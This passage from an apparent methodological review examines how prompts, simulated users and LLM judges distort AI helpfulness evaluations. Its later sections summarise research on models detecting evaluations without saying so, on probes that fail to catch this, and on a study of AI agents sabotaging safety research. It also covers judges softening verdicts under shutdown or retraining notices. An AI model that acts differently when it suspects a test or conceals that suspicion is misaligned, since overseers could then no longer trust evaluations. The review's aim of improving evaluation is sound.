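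Both studies measured task completion, which is close to helpfulness but not the same. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some of these disagreements reflect known errors in τ-bench. Others could come from customers who believed the agent when it said a refund had gone through.

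### What simulated users are still good for

In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated users rank agents in the wrong order. *SimulatorArena* (2025) comes closer, because it compares simulated and real users' ratings of different assistants. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that simulated users agreed better with people when given profiles of the users they stood in for. *PRISM-X* (2026) could also help locate the source of any error. Its simulated users rank the same four models as the people they represent, either after reading those people's conversations or after having their own. A difference between the two sets of rankings would suggest that how simulated users converse affects the ranking, not just how they judge.

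Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. They suggest then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. Seshadri and colleagues advise using several simulated users instead of one. Agreement among them would show that a result doesn't depend on a single model, but they could all share a tendency to volunteer information.

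### Judges compared with people

A simulated user may also rate the assistant at the end of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the human participants' conversations and the survey those participants had completed. On a three-point scale for whether the agent felt human-like, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the scale's range. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again, but 0.15 points lower for completing the task.

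Automated judges can score responses too generously and also rank them differently from people. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would correct the average but not the ranking. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored responses an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did. Their scores had rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.30 with the human ones, so they often disagreed with people about which responses were better. Agreement also depends on the task. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5's scores correlated with people's at 0.58 for recreated pictures, far higher than for job messages or funny phrases.

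Some automated judges are stricter than people. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored its own reports on bias in criminal sentencing slightly lower overall than human evaluators did, and much lower (0.75 compared with 0.94) on how well they explained the limitations of their data. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges avoided both ends of the scale. Such a judge would score poor responses too high and excellent ones too low, which would make assistants look more alike without necessarily changing their ranking.

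These comparisons show that judges and people disagree, but they don't explain why. Swapping the judge in ProactBench reduced GPT-5.5's lead, but that result doesn't identify the cause either. Experiments that keep the responses fixed and change only the judge's prompt can identify some of the causes.

### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included good answers, subtly flawed ones, refusals and openly harmful material. The ordinary system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. Three other versions each added a short notice about the consequences: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

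The judges generally became more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that, on two safety benchmarks, the notices reduced the share of responses judged unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the notice. The paper's detailed results imply smaller average reductions, from about 0.3 to 2.6 points, though the average share still fell for every judge and notice. The largest single change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which judged 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers on one benchmark unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with a notice promising wide release.

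That result is odd, because a judge that took consequences into account should be stricter when its approval could release an unsafe model to millions of people. Gupta and colleagues suggest that judges have learned to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler possibility is that they react to any notice labelled as important. All three notices also mentioned evaluation and safety, while the ordinary prompt mentioned neither. Testing a notice about a routine safety evaluation with no consequences would help separate these explanations.

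Most of the responses came from safety tests, but 320 answered general questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, which is closer to a test of helpfulness. The table shows, in percentage points, how the notices changed the share of these 320 responses that DeepSeek-V3 judged unsafe.

| Response | Judged unsafe without a notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5.0% | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
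| Flawed answer | 73.8% | −7.5 | −6.3 | −12.5 |
| Refusal | 55.0% | +8.8 | +11.3 | +3.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 labeled more than half of the refusals unsafe although they contained nothing harmful, so the label probably meant something like "bad". The notices made it judge flawed answers more leniently and refusals more harshly. Qwen2.5-72B shifted the same way. An assistant that answers every question badly could therefore overtake one that declines too often, although each row covers only 80 responses.

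Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But they searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". At least a few of these would probably appear by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous requests. The count of zero may mean that the search didn't work properly, which someone could check by reading a sample of the reasoning.

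### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Some automated systems send a rejected answer back for revision and leave its earlier score in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score affects the next one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random.

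Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14.4 percentage points. The effect was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B and undetectable for Llama 3.1 8B.

This result shows harshness rather than generosity, but every earlier score in the experiment was below the pass mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test whether a high earlier score would make a judge more generous, and their closer look at GPT-4.1 gives mixed evidence. On one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as one of 3.9 did. On a summary, the new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. GPT-4.1 may have been responding partly to the number and partly to being told that someone had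 rejected an earlier version.

The error would not affect all responses equally. In a system that shows earlier scores only for revisions, the same text would tend to score lower as a second attempt than as a first. The average drop also varied by task, from close to zero for code reviews to about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. These scores rate general quality, so they are more directly relevant to helpfulness than safety verdicts are.

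Misleading labels had a similar effect on a practical task. GPT-4.1 judged whether messages from a business messaging system broke its rules, and an earlier classifier had labelled all of these messages correctly. GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time on its own and 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from a supposed earlier attempt. Telling the model to disregard such information prevented the loss of accuracy on this task but did not reduce the drop in the summary's score. Kapetanovic and colleagues regard leaving the information out as the direct safeguard.

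### The order and labels of a rubric

Changing a rubric's layout can change the scores it produces, even when the criteria stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges on four benchmarks of general response quality. They listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

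Reversing the order changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and between 32% and 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, but Li and colleagues don't report how many scores would change if the judge saw the same prompt twice.

Scores changed in both directions, and their overall distribution stayed much the same except for Qwen3-8B. Layout therefore mostly added noise rather than making scores more generous. Averaging over thousands of responses would remove most of that noise, but it might still affect a comparison of two assistants on a few dozen tasks. The study did not test whether layout changed the ranking of any assistants.

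A change in a judge's scores doesn't necessarily reduce their agreement with human scores. With the reversed order, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on one benchmark rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Roman numerals also slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on that benchmark, but reduced Qwen3-8B's.

When the prompt included an example answer with a score between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give the response they were judging a similar score. An example with full marks changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any change of order or labels did, but it generally brought judges' scores closer to people's.

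## How can an evaluation measure and limit the effect of its own cues?

An evaluator can easily delete a cue from a judge's prompt, but cues that reach the assistant are harder to deal with, because the evaluator may not know what the assistant has inferred, and removing one hint can leave others in place. Economists have the same difficulty with human subjects. One of their solutions is to add a hint whose direction they know and measure how far it moves the result.

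### Bracketing behaviour between opposite hints

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth start from a person's *natural action*, meaning what that person would do with no wish to please the experimenter. An experiment records the natural action plus a hidden demand effect of unknown size and direction. Comparing two conditions removes the hidden effect only if it is the same in both:

measured difference = true difference + demand effect in condition 1 − demand effect in condition 0

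In their example, someone would naturally give away $4 of $10 whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. When the recipient knows, the giver guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, the giver guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment then shows a $5 difference although the true difference is zero. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the conditions create the different guesses.

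To measure the effect of its cues, an evaluation can run each condition with a positive demand treatment, in which participants read that the experimenter expects more of the behaviour, and a negative one, in which they read that the experimenter expects less. The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the positive treatment doesn't lower the average and the negative one doesn't raise it. It also assumes that the natural action lies between the two results, which holds if people want to please the experimenter and learn at least as much about the experimenter's wishes from the added statement as from the rest of the experiment. Otherwise, people who had already picked up a strong hint to be generous might give more than they naturally would, even after reading that the experimenter expects less.

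Under these assumptions, the average natural action lies between the averages under the negative and positive treatments. The true difference between two conditions lies between these limits:

lowest difference = condition 1 with the negative treatment − condition 0 with the positive treatment

highest difference = condition 1 with the positive treatment − condition 0 with the negative treatment

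Each limit allows for the worst case, in which demand pushes the two conditions in opposite directions.

The researchers tried a weak and a strong form of this treatment on about 19,000 people in seven online experiments. The 11 tasks included games about sharing, trust, bargaining and lying; choices about risk and the timing of payments; and a dull keyboard task with and without pay.

| | Weak treatment | Strong treatment |
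|---|---|---|
| What participants read | The researchers expect people who see these instructions to do more (or less) than they normally would | Participants will do the researchers a favour by doing more (or less) than they normally would |
| Average gap between positive and negative versions | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Range across tasks | About 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
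| Bounds on how much pay increased effort | 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.21 standard deviations |

The clumsy reference to people "who see these instructions" makes the statement in the weak treatment true, because the researchers did expect more from participants who read it. This matters in practice because participants who are used to deception might ignore the statement.

The World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects* warns that standard deviations can mislead about whether an effect is modest, so the average of 0.13 may not be as small as it sounds. Suppose an assistant points out the wrong date in 30% of emails. A yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, so an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about six points. If the assistant points out the date in only 2% of emails, the same effect is about 1.8 points,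 which nearly doubles the rate.

Researchers can check the first assumption by including a group that receives no demand treatment. In a separate experiment, people did a task without a treatment and then again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and 5% did the opposite. Researchers can't check the second assumption directly, because nobody observes the natural action.

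Five earlier dictator-game studies provide indirect evidence for the second assumption. Four varied how anonymous the giver was, and one varied whether a white foreigner was present during an experiment in Sierra Leone. On average, these changes reduced giving by about 21%. By comparison, the gap was 17% between the weak treatments and 42% between the strong ones. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth find the comparison encouraging, but it also suggests that a weak statement may not outweigh the cues in some laboratories. The comparison is rough because anonymity can affect giving for reasons unrelated to the experimenter's wishes.

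Researchers can also test how robust a finding is by hinting at the opposite result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the strong treatment to push against the well-known tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Students asked to give low values still valued a one-in-ten chance of $10 at $0.74 more than its expected value of $1, and those asked to give high values still valued a nine-in-ten chance at $2.89 less than its expected value of $9.

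In their 2026 review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson treat bounding demand effects as a backup that works well when concerns remain despite good design. Their evidence is about people, so their advice needs some adjustment for language models.

### An example with two assistants

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant points out more mistakes unasked than its old one. It sends both assistants the same emails with planted errors and asks only for a grammar check. It then runs the test twice more with a sentence added to the system prompt. The first time, the sentence says the evaluator expects assistants that read these instructions to comment on fewer errors than they normally would, and the second time it says more. All the rates in this example are invented.

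| Extra sentence | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 52% |
| Evaluator expects fewer comments | 24% | 45% |
| Evaluator expects more comments | 41% | 60% |

If the assumptions hold, the old assistant's undistorted rate is between 24% and 41%, and the new one's is between 45% and 60%. The measured improvement is 22 points (52 − 30), but within these bounds the undistorted improvement could be as low as 4 points (45 − 41) or as high as 36 (60 − 24). The company can say that the new assistant volunteers more corrections, but it should be cautious about claiming a 22-point improvement.

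These limits don't account for sampling error. With 100 emails in each cell, and treating the cells as independent, the 95% margin of error on the four-point figure is about ±14 points, so the company would need many more emails to rule out the possibility of no improvement.

The company could also compare the assistants when both have read the same extra sentence. The improvement is then 21 points when the evaluator expects fewer comments (45 − 24) and 19 when the evaluator expects more (60 − 41). Using the same sentence is meant to give both assistants the same belief about what the evaluator wants, so that different guesses can't explain the gap. This works fully only if the sentence overrides whatever each assistant had inferred before and both respond to that belief by the same amount.

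### When the model treats the hint as an order

Suppose that both assistants follow the extra sentence as an instruction. The old one comments on 3% of the errors when the evaluator expects fewer comments and 96% when the evaluator expects more. The new one comments on 2% and 98%. The possible improvement then runs from −94 points (2 − 96) to +95 (98 − 3), so the company can't tell whether the new assistant is better. Giving both assistants the same positive sentence doesn't help either, because the two-point difference between 98% and 96% would measure how well they follow an order and would no longer show any difference in what they volunteer.

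Such wide bounds don't show that the original scores of 30% and 52% were wrong. The gap between the positive and negative treatments is an upper limit on the effect of any hints in the ordinary prompt. For an obedient model, that limit can be very high even if the ordinary prompt contains no hints.

The economists' model assumes that the added sentence changes only what participants believe the experimenter wants, not what they would naturally do. This is fairly plausible for a person dividing $10, who has the same reasons to keep the money after reading that the researchers expect generosity. An assistant trained to follow its system prompt may have no comparable reason not to comply. For such a model, the evaluator's stated expectation can become part of the task, and the upper bound is then close to the prompted rate.

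An evaluator can test whether the assistant treats the statement of expectation as a request by adding a fourth version of the prompt that plainly asks it to comment on any errors. If the statement raises the rate of comments as much as the plain request does, the assistant is probably treating it as one. The evaluator could then try a weaker hint, such as naming the attached file "overlooked errors". Weaker hints give narrower bounds, but these cover only hidden cues no stronger than the hint. Reporting results for several strengths would let readers judge which is closest to the cues in the actual prompt.

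The bounds can also be too narrow. If any mention of errors draws the assistant's attention to them, its rate might be 45% after the negative sentence, 50% after the positive one, and 30% with no extra sentence. The bounds would then exclude 30%, which may well be the undistorted rate. Running the version without an extra sentence would reveal this problem, so it is worth doing even though the formulas for the bounds don't use the result.

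### Keeping the purpose out of the prompt

Preventing a hint is usually better than measuring its effect. According to Winichakul and colleagues, an earlier survey by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson found that the vast majority of published economic experiments hide the hypothesis by using abstract wording, showing each participant only one condition, or revealing the stages one at a time. Most also pay participants according to their choices and keep those choices anonymous.

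Some of these habits carry over easily to assistants. An evaluator can start a new conversation for each version of a task so that the model can't compare them. Abstract wording is less suitable, because calling the landlord "Party B" might remove a hint, but the request would no longer look like one from a tenant. Payment for choices has no obvious equivalent for a model. A simpler safeguard is to hide the scoring criteria from the assistant, as ProactBench does with its rubric.

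Evaluators can easily overlook hints they wrote themselves, so it helps to check whether someone else can guess the evaluation's purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) ran this check on 576 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read each study's instructions and correctly inferred what the researchers were investigating in 65.2% of cases.

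The rate at which models recognised a study's purpose varied greatly by subject. At least half of the models recognised the purpose of each bargaining study that the audit could assess, but fewer than half did so for each study of crowd movement. Famous games are easy to recognise whatever the wording, so careful editing may not hide the purpose of a well-known test.

An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%, and *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the rise as a sign that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the mix of studies could account for some of the difference. Running the older models on all 576 studies would give a better comparison.

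The audit also found that about half of the prompts constrained the behaviour that the studies were supposed to discover. For example, one study of how false news spreads instructed its simulated people to demonstrate confirmation bias. The auditors then reproduced five experiments under stricter rules, and the published patterns often vanished or reversed. These reproductions don't isolate the effect of guessing a study's purpose, because the rules also covered matters such as the simulated people's memories and interactions.

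A high guessing rate shows that a model can infer a prompt's purpose when asked to guess it. It doesn't show that the model would infer the purpose while doing the task, or that this would change its response. In human participants, Woodley and colleagues changed beliefs about the hypothesis without changing behaviour. The audit is therefore most useful for finding prompts that need rewriting or a demand treatment.

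In an audit of the landlord test, a model that notices the impossible date, 31 June, may conclude that the test is about spotting mistakes. Noticing the date is the ability the evaluator wants to measure, so the audit would need to check the surrounding wording separately. The evaluator could give the auditing models the same prompts with the date corrected. If they still guess that the test is about overlooked mistakes, the wording must be suggesting it.

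### Screening words and searching reasoning

An easier check is to search the prompts for words that give away the answer. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents noticed when the tools they had been using stopped working. Several groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. Automated checks scanned every user message for words linked to a particular group, and the tool descriptions for comparisons that might hint at which group to use.

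Ye also searched the models' reasoning for mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment, and reports results for two of the four models. DeepSeek V4 Pro made none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning. MiMo-V2.5 made 37 in 44,240, or less than 0.1%, but they occurred in 8 of 273 episodes, or about 3%. The share of episodes is more informative, because a single mention could affect everything an agent does later in the same episode.

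Another part of Ye's study shows that screening can catch a prompt that gives away the answer but can miss a framing effect that changes the result just as much. Some versions described the tool groups as rival providers of the same information, while others described them as complementary sources that each supplied a different part. Neither description revealed which group was working, so both passed the checks. The agents used fewer groups per turn under the "rival" description in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In one setting, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to using about one.

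### Tasks from real use

Even a carefully worded task can look artificial if, for example, the inbox is too tidy or the user never makes a typing error. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting with real tasks that people have given to an assistant.

The UK government's AI Security Institute took this approach when it studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each record. The researchers then had models do those tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tools. They had studied Claude Code closely enough to imitate its tools and how it managed long conversations.

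To check the simulation, the researchers showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from the test environment, and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Most of the others scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A score slightly below 50% suggests that a model couldn't tell the transcripts apart, but a score far below it would suggest that the model could detect a difference and misinterpreted it. Evaluators should therefore look at the distance from 50% in either direction.

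The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, even though the scenarios ran in the same environment. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce suspicion of the environment, but an assistant may reasonably be suspicious of an unusual, high-stakes request wherever it appears. If real users also made such requests, the assistant would be just as suspicious of them, and the test could still predict its behaviour. This reasoning doesn't apply to requests that occur almost only in tests.

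Real tasks should be more useful for testing everyday helpfulness than for testing sabotage, because ordinary requests are plentiful. But the study measured sabotage and refusals, so it doesn't show how much realism changes a helpfulness score. The tasks also came from a single institute whose staff study AI safety, and summarizing a request can remove incidental details that made it look real.

For the landlord test, an evaluator could ask tenants for permission to use emails they had already written. Someone would have to read every email to find the genuine mistakes, and might miss some. Many emails would contain none, so the evaluator would need a larger collection. Planting errors takes less work because the evaluator already knows the right answers. As a compromise, the evaluator could plant a few errors in real emails and check whether the assistant finds the genuine and planted ones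 at similar rates.

### Why detecting awareness is unreliable

If evaluators could tell when an assistant suspects a test, they could discard those conversations and score the rest. Many developers already report how often models mention being tested. But a low rate is hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude Opus on what they mentioned unprompted and on how they answered when asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test.

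| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified tests when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only spontaneous remarks would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests, even though it was much better at identifying them. Asking the model directly can also mislead, because the question may make it suspect a test when it had not done so during the task.

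Discarding conversations can also hide the problem. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the model running the test could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again if the assistant refused or said that it was being tested. If the assistant makes no such remark on the second attempt, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or it may still suspect one without saying so. The researchers therefore counted these remarks in the last attempt, in any attempt, and as an average over all attempts. Counting only the last attempt would understate the assistant's suspicion.

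Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this problem. *Model Organism* trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified the model as one that follows this rule, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a standard multiple-choice exam and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' requests. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. The symbol therefore seemed to track the model's recognition of tests reasonably well.

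The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. None of the ten probes or two other kinds of method they used was consistently better than chance. They built every method on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The extra training may have changed how the model represents a test, in which case the methods might work better on a model without that training. But the tests in this experiment were fairly obvious, so the failure still suggests that the methods would struggle with harder cases.

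The wording used to build a probe can affect its results more than the choice of model does. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed each pair around the same tasks. Noël used every pair to build a probe for each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and checked whether larger models seemed more aware of tests.

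The correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another that differed only in its description of ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded either that awareness increases with size or that it decreases, depending on the pair.

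Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimated that a design with one pair of wordings had a reliability of 0.018 for comparing models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an unlimited number of test questions, the easier change for most studies, would raise this to only 0.021, while adding an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

Noël also found that differences in form between test questions and real requests can account for much of a probe's success. A probe built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

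These findings concern one way of measuring a model's internal sense of being tested, and do not show that models lack one. The earlier probe results from Heidari and colleagues deserve similar caution, although they did not rely on a single pair of prompts. For a helpfulness score, it is more direct to compare behaviour under different frames, as in the paired-prompt protocol. The evaluator wants to know whether the assistant helps less or more when it suspects a test, and can measure that without knowing exactly when it suspects one.

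### Blinding human raters

*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing which version they are using or rating. In a double-blind study, the person running the session doesn't know either, so they can't reveal it through tone or manner. To compare two assistants this way, the evaluator can remove the names, give both the same interface and show their answers in random order. A colleague who doesn't know which is which can then collect the ratings.

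To check whether raters recognised an assistant by its style, the evaluator can ask them afterwards which version they think they rated. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. A higher success rate is harder to interpret, because raters may have recognised the new assistant's style or correctly assumed that the better answers came from the newer version.

Blinding to identity doesn't remove the wish to please the researcher. Anonymous ratings should help with that, though the evidence is mixed. In some of the dictator game studies that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth review, even the experimenter couldn't link a choice to a person. Two early studies found that this reduced giving considerably, while a later one found little effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth also cite the economist George Loewenstein's suggestion that the anonymity procedures may themselves have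 created demand. Participants who receive elaborate assurances that nobody will ever know how much they gave could easily infer that the experimenter expects them to keep the money.

An evaluation form that stresses at length how welcome criticism is may lead people to look for faults in the assistant. A short statement that the answers are anonymous is less likely to have this effect.

### Placebo arms and measured expectations

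Blinding removes a product's description from the study, whereas a *placebo arm* measures the description's effect. In the simplest form, one group receives the description without the improvement, like the people in Kosch and colleagues' study who believed that an AI was adjusting their puzzles. A fuller design varies the description and the assistant separately, as Morabito and colleagues did. The following average ratings, on a five-point scale, are invented.

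| | Used the old assistant | Used the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Told it was the old one | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Told it was the new one | 3.9 | 4.2 |

A company that simply announced its new assistant and asked for ratings would compare 3.5 with 4.2 and report a gain of 0.7 points. In the table, 0.3 points of this gain come from the assistant (3.8 − 3.5) and 0.4 from the description (3.9 − 3.5). These add up to the full gain because the description has the same effect on both assistants. In a real study, people told to expect a great improvement might be especially disappointed with the old assistant, and the company would then have to report the description's effect on each assistant separately.

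A placebo arm, in which half of the participants rate the old assistant under a new name, requires misleading them, so the researchers have to explain the deception afterwards. The design also needs more people than a simple comparison, and it fails if participants see through the description, as someone who has used the old assistant every day probably will. Unless some of the ratings are anonymous, researchers also can't tell whether participants' impressions changed or they were just being polite.

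Researchers should also ask people before they start how helpful they expect the assistant to be. If the two descriptions produce the same expectations, the manipulation didn't work, and similar final ratings would be little evidence about whether expectations matter. Their answers are less useful for correcting the final ratings, because people who expect more may also be more enthusiastic or better at using the assistant. Subtracting the apparent effect of expectations could therefore remove some of the assistant's real benefit.

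Asking participants to predict a rating can affect the rating they give, since someone who has just predicted a five may want to be consistent. To measure this effect, researchers can ask a random half of the participants for a prediction and compare the two halves' final ratings. Questions about the study's purpose have a similar problem. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth asked people after each task what they thought the researchers wanted to find, and acknowledge that the replies may be influenced by demand effects. Asking after the task at least prevents the question from affecting it.

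### Matching the control to the problem

No single control deals with every cue, and some controls are much cheaper than others. An evaluator with a small budget could start with those that need only editing or rescoring.

| Source of inflation | Control | Cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reveals what the test measures | Search for telling words and ask other models to guess the purpose | Low | Framing effects, and famous tests that models recognise anyway |
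| Hidden hints that remain after editing | Positive and negative demand treatments | Two extra runs per assistant | Little use if the assistant obeys the treatment as an order |
| Assistant suspects a test | Same task under evaluation, deployment and neutral frames | Three times as many runs | Signs of a test that appear in every frame |
| Artificial tasks | Tasks from real use | Permission, privacy checks and finding the right answers | Unusual requests that still look like tests |
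| Explicit request for the help being measured | Runs with and without the request | Twice as many runs | How many real users would make the request |
| Simulated user volunteers too much | Comparison with people on a sample of tasks | Recruiting and paying participants | Differences between paid participants and real customers |
| Names, earlier scores or consequences in the judge's prompt | Remove them and rescore the saved responses | Low | The judge's own preferences, such as for longer answers |
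| Rubric rewards what the developer's assistant does best | Someone outside the company writes the rubric before seeing any answers | Expert time | Disagreement about what counts as help |
| Raters expect a better product | Hide the name, or add a placebo arm | More participants, and a later explanation of any deception | Assistants that raters recognise by their style |
| Raters want to please the researcher | Anonymous ratings collected by someone with no stake in the result | Low online, higher in person | Sincere misjudgements, such as feeling faster while working more slowly |
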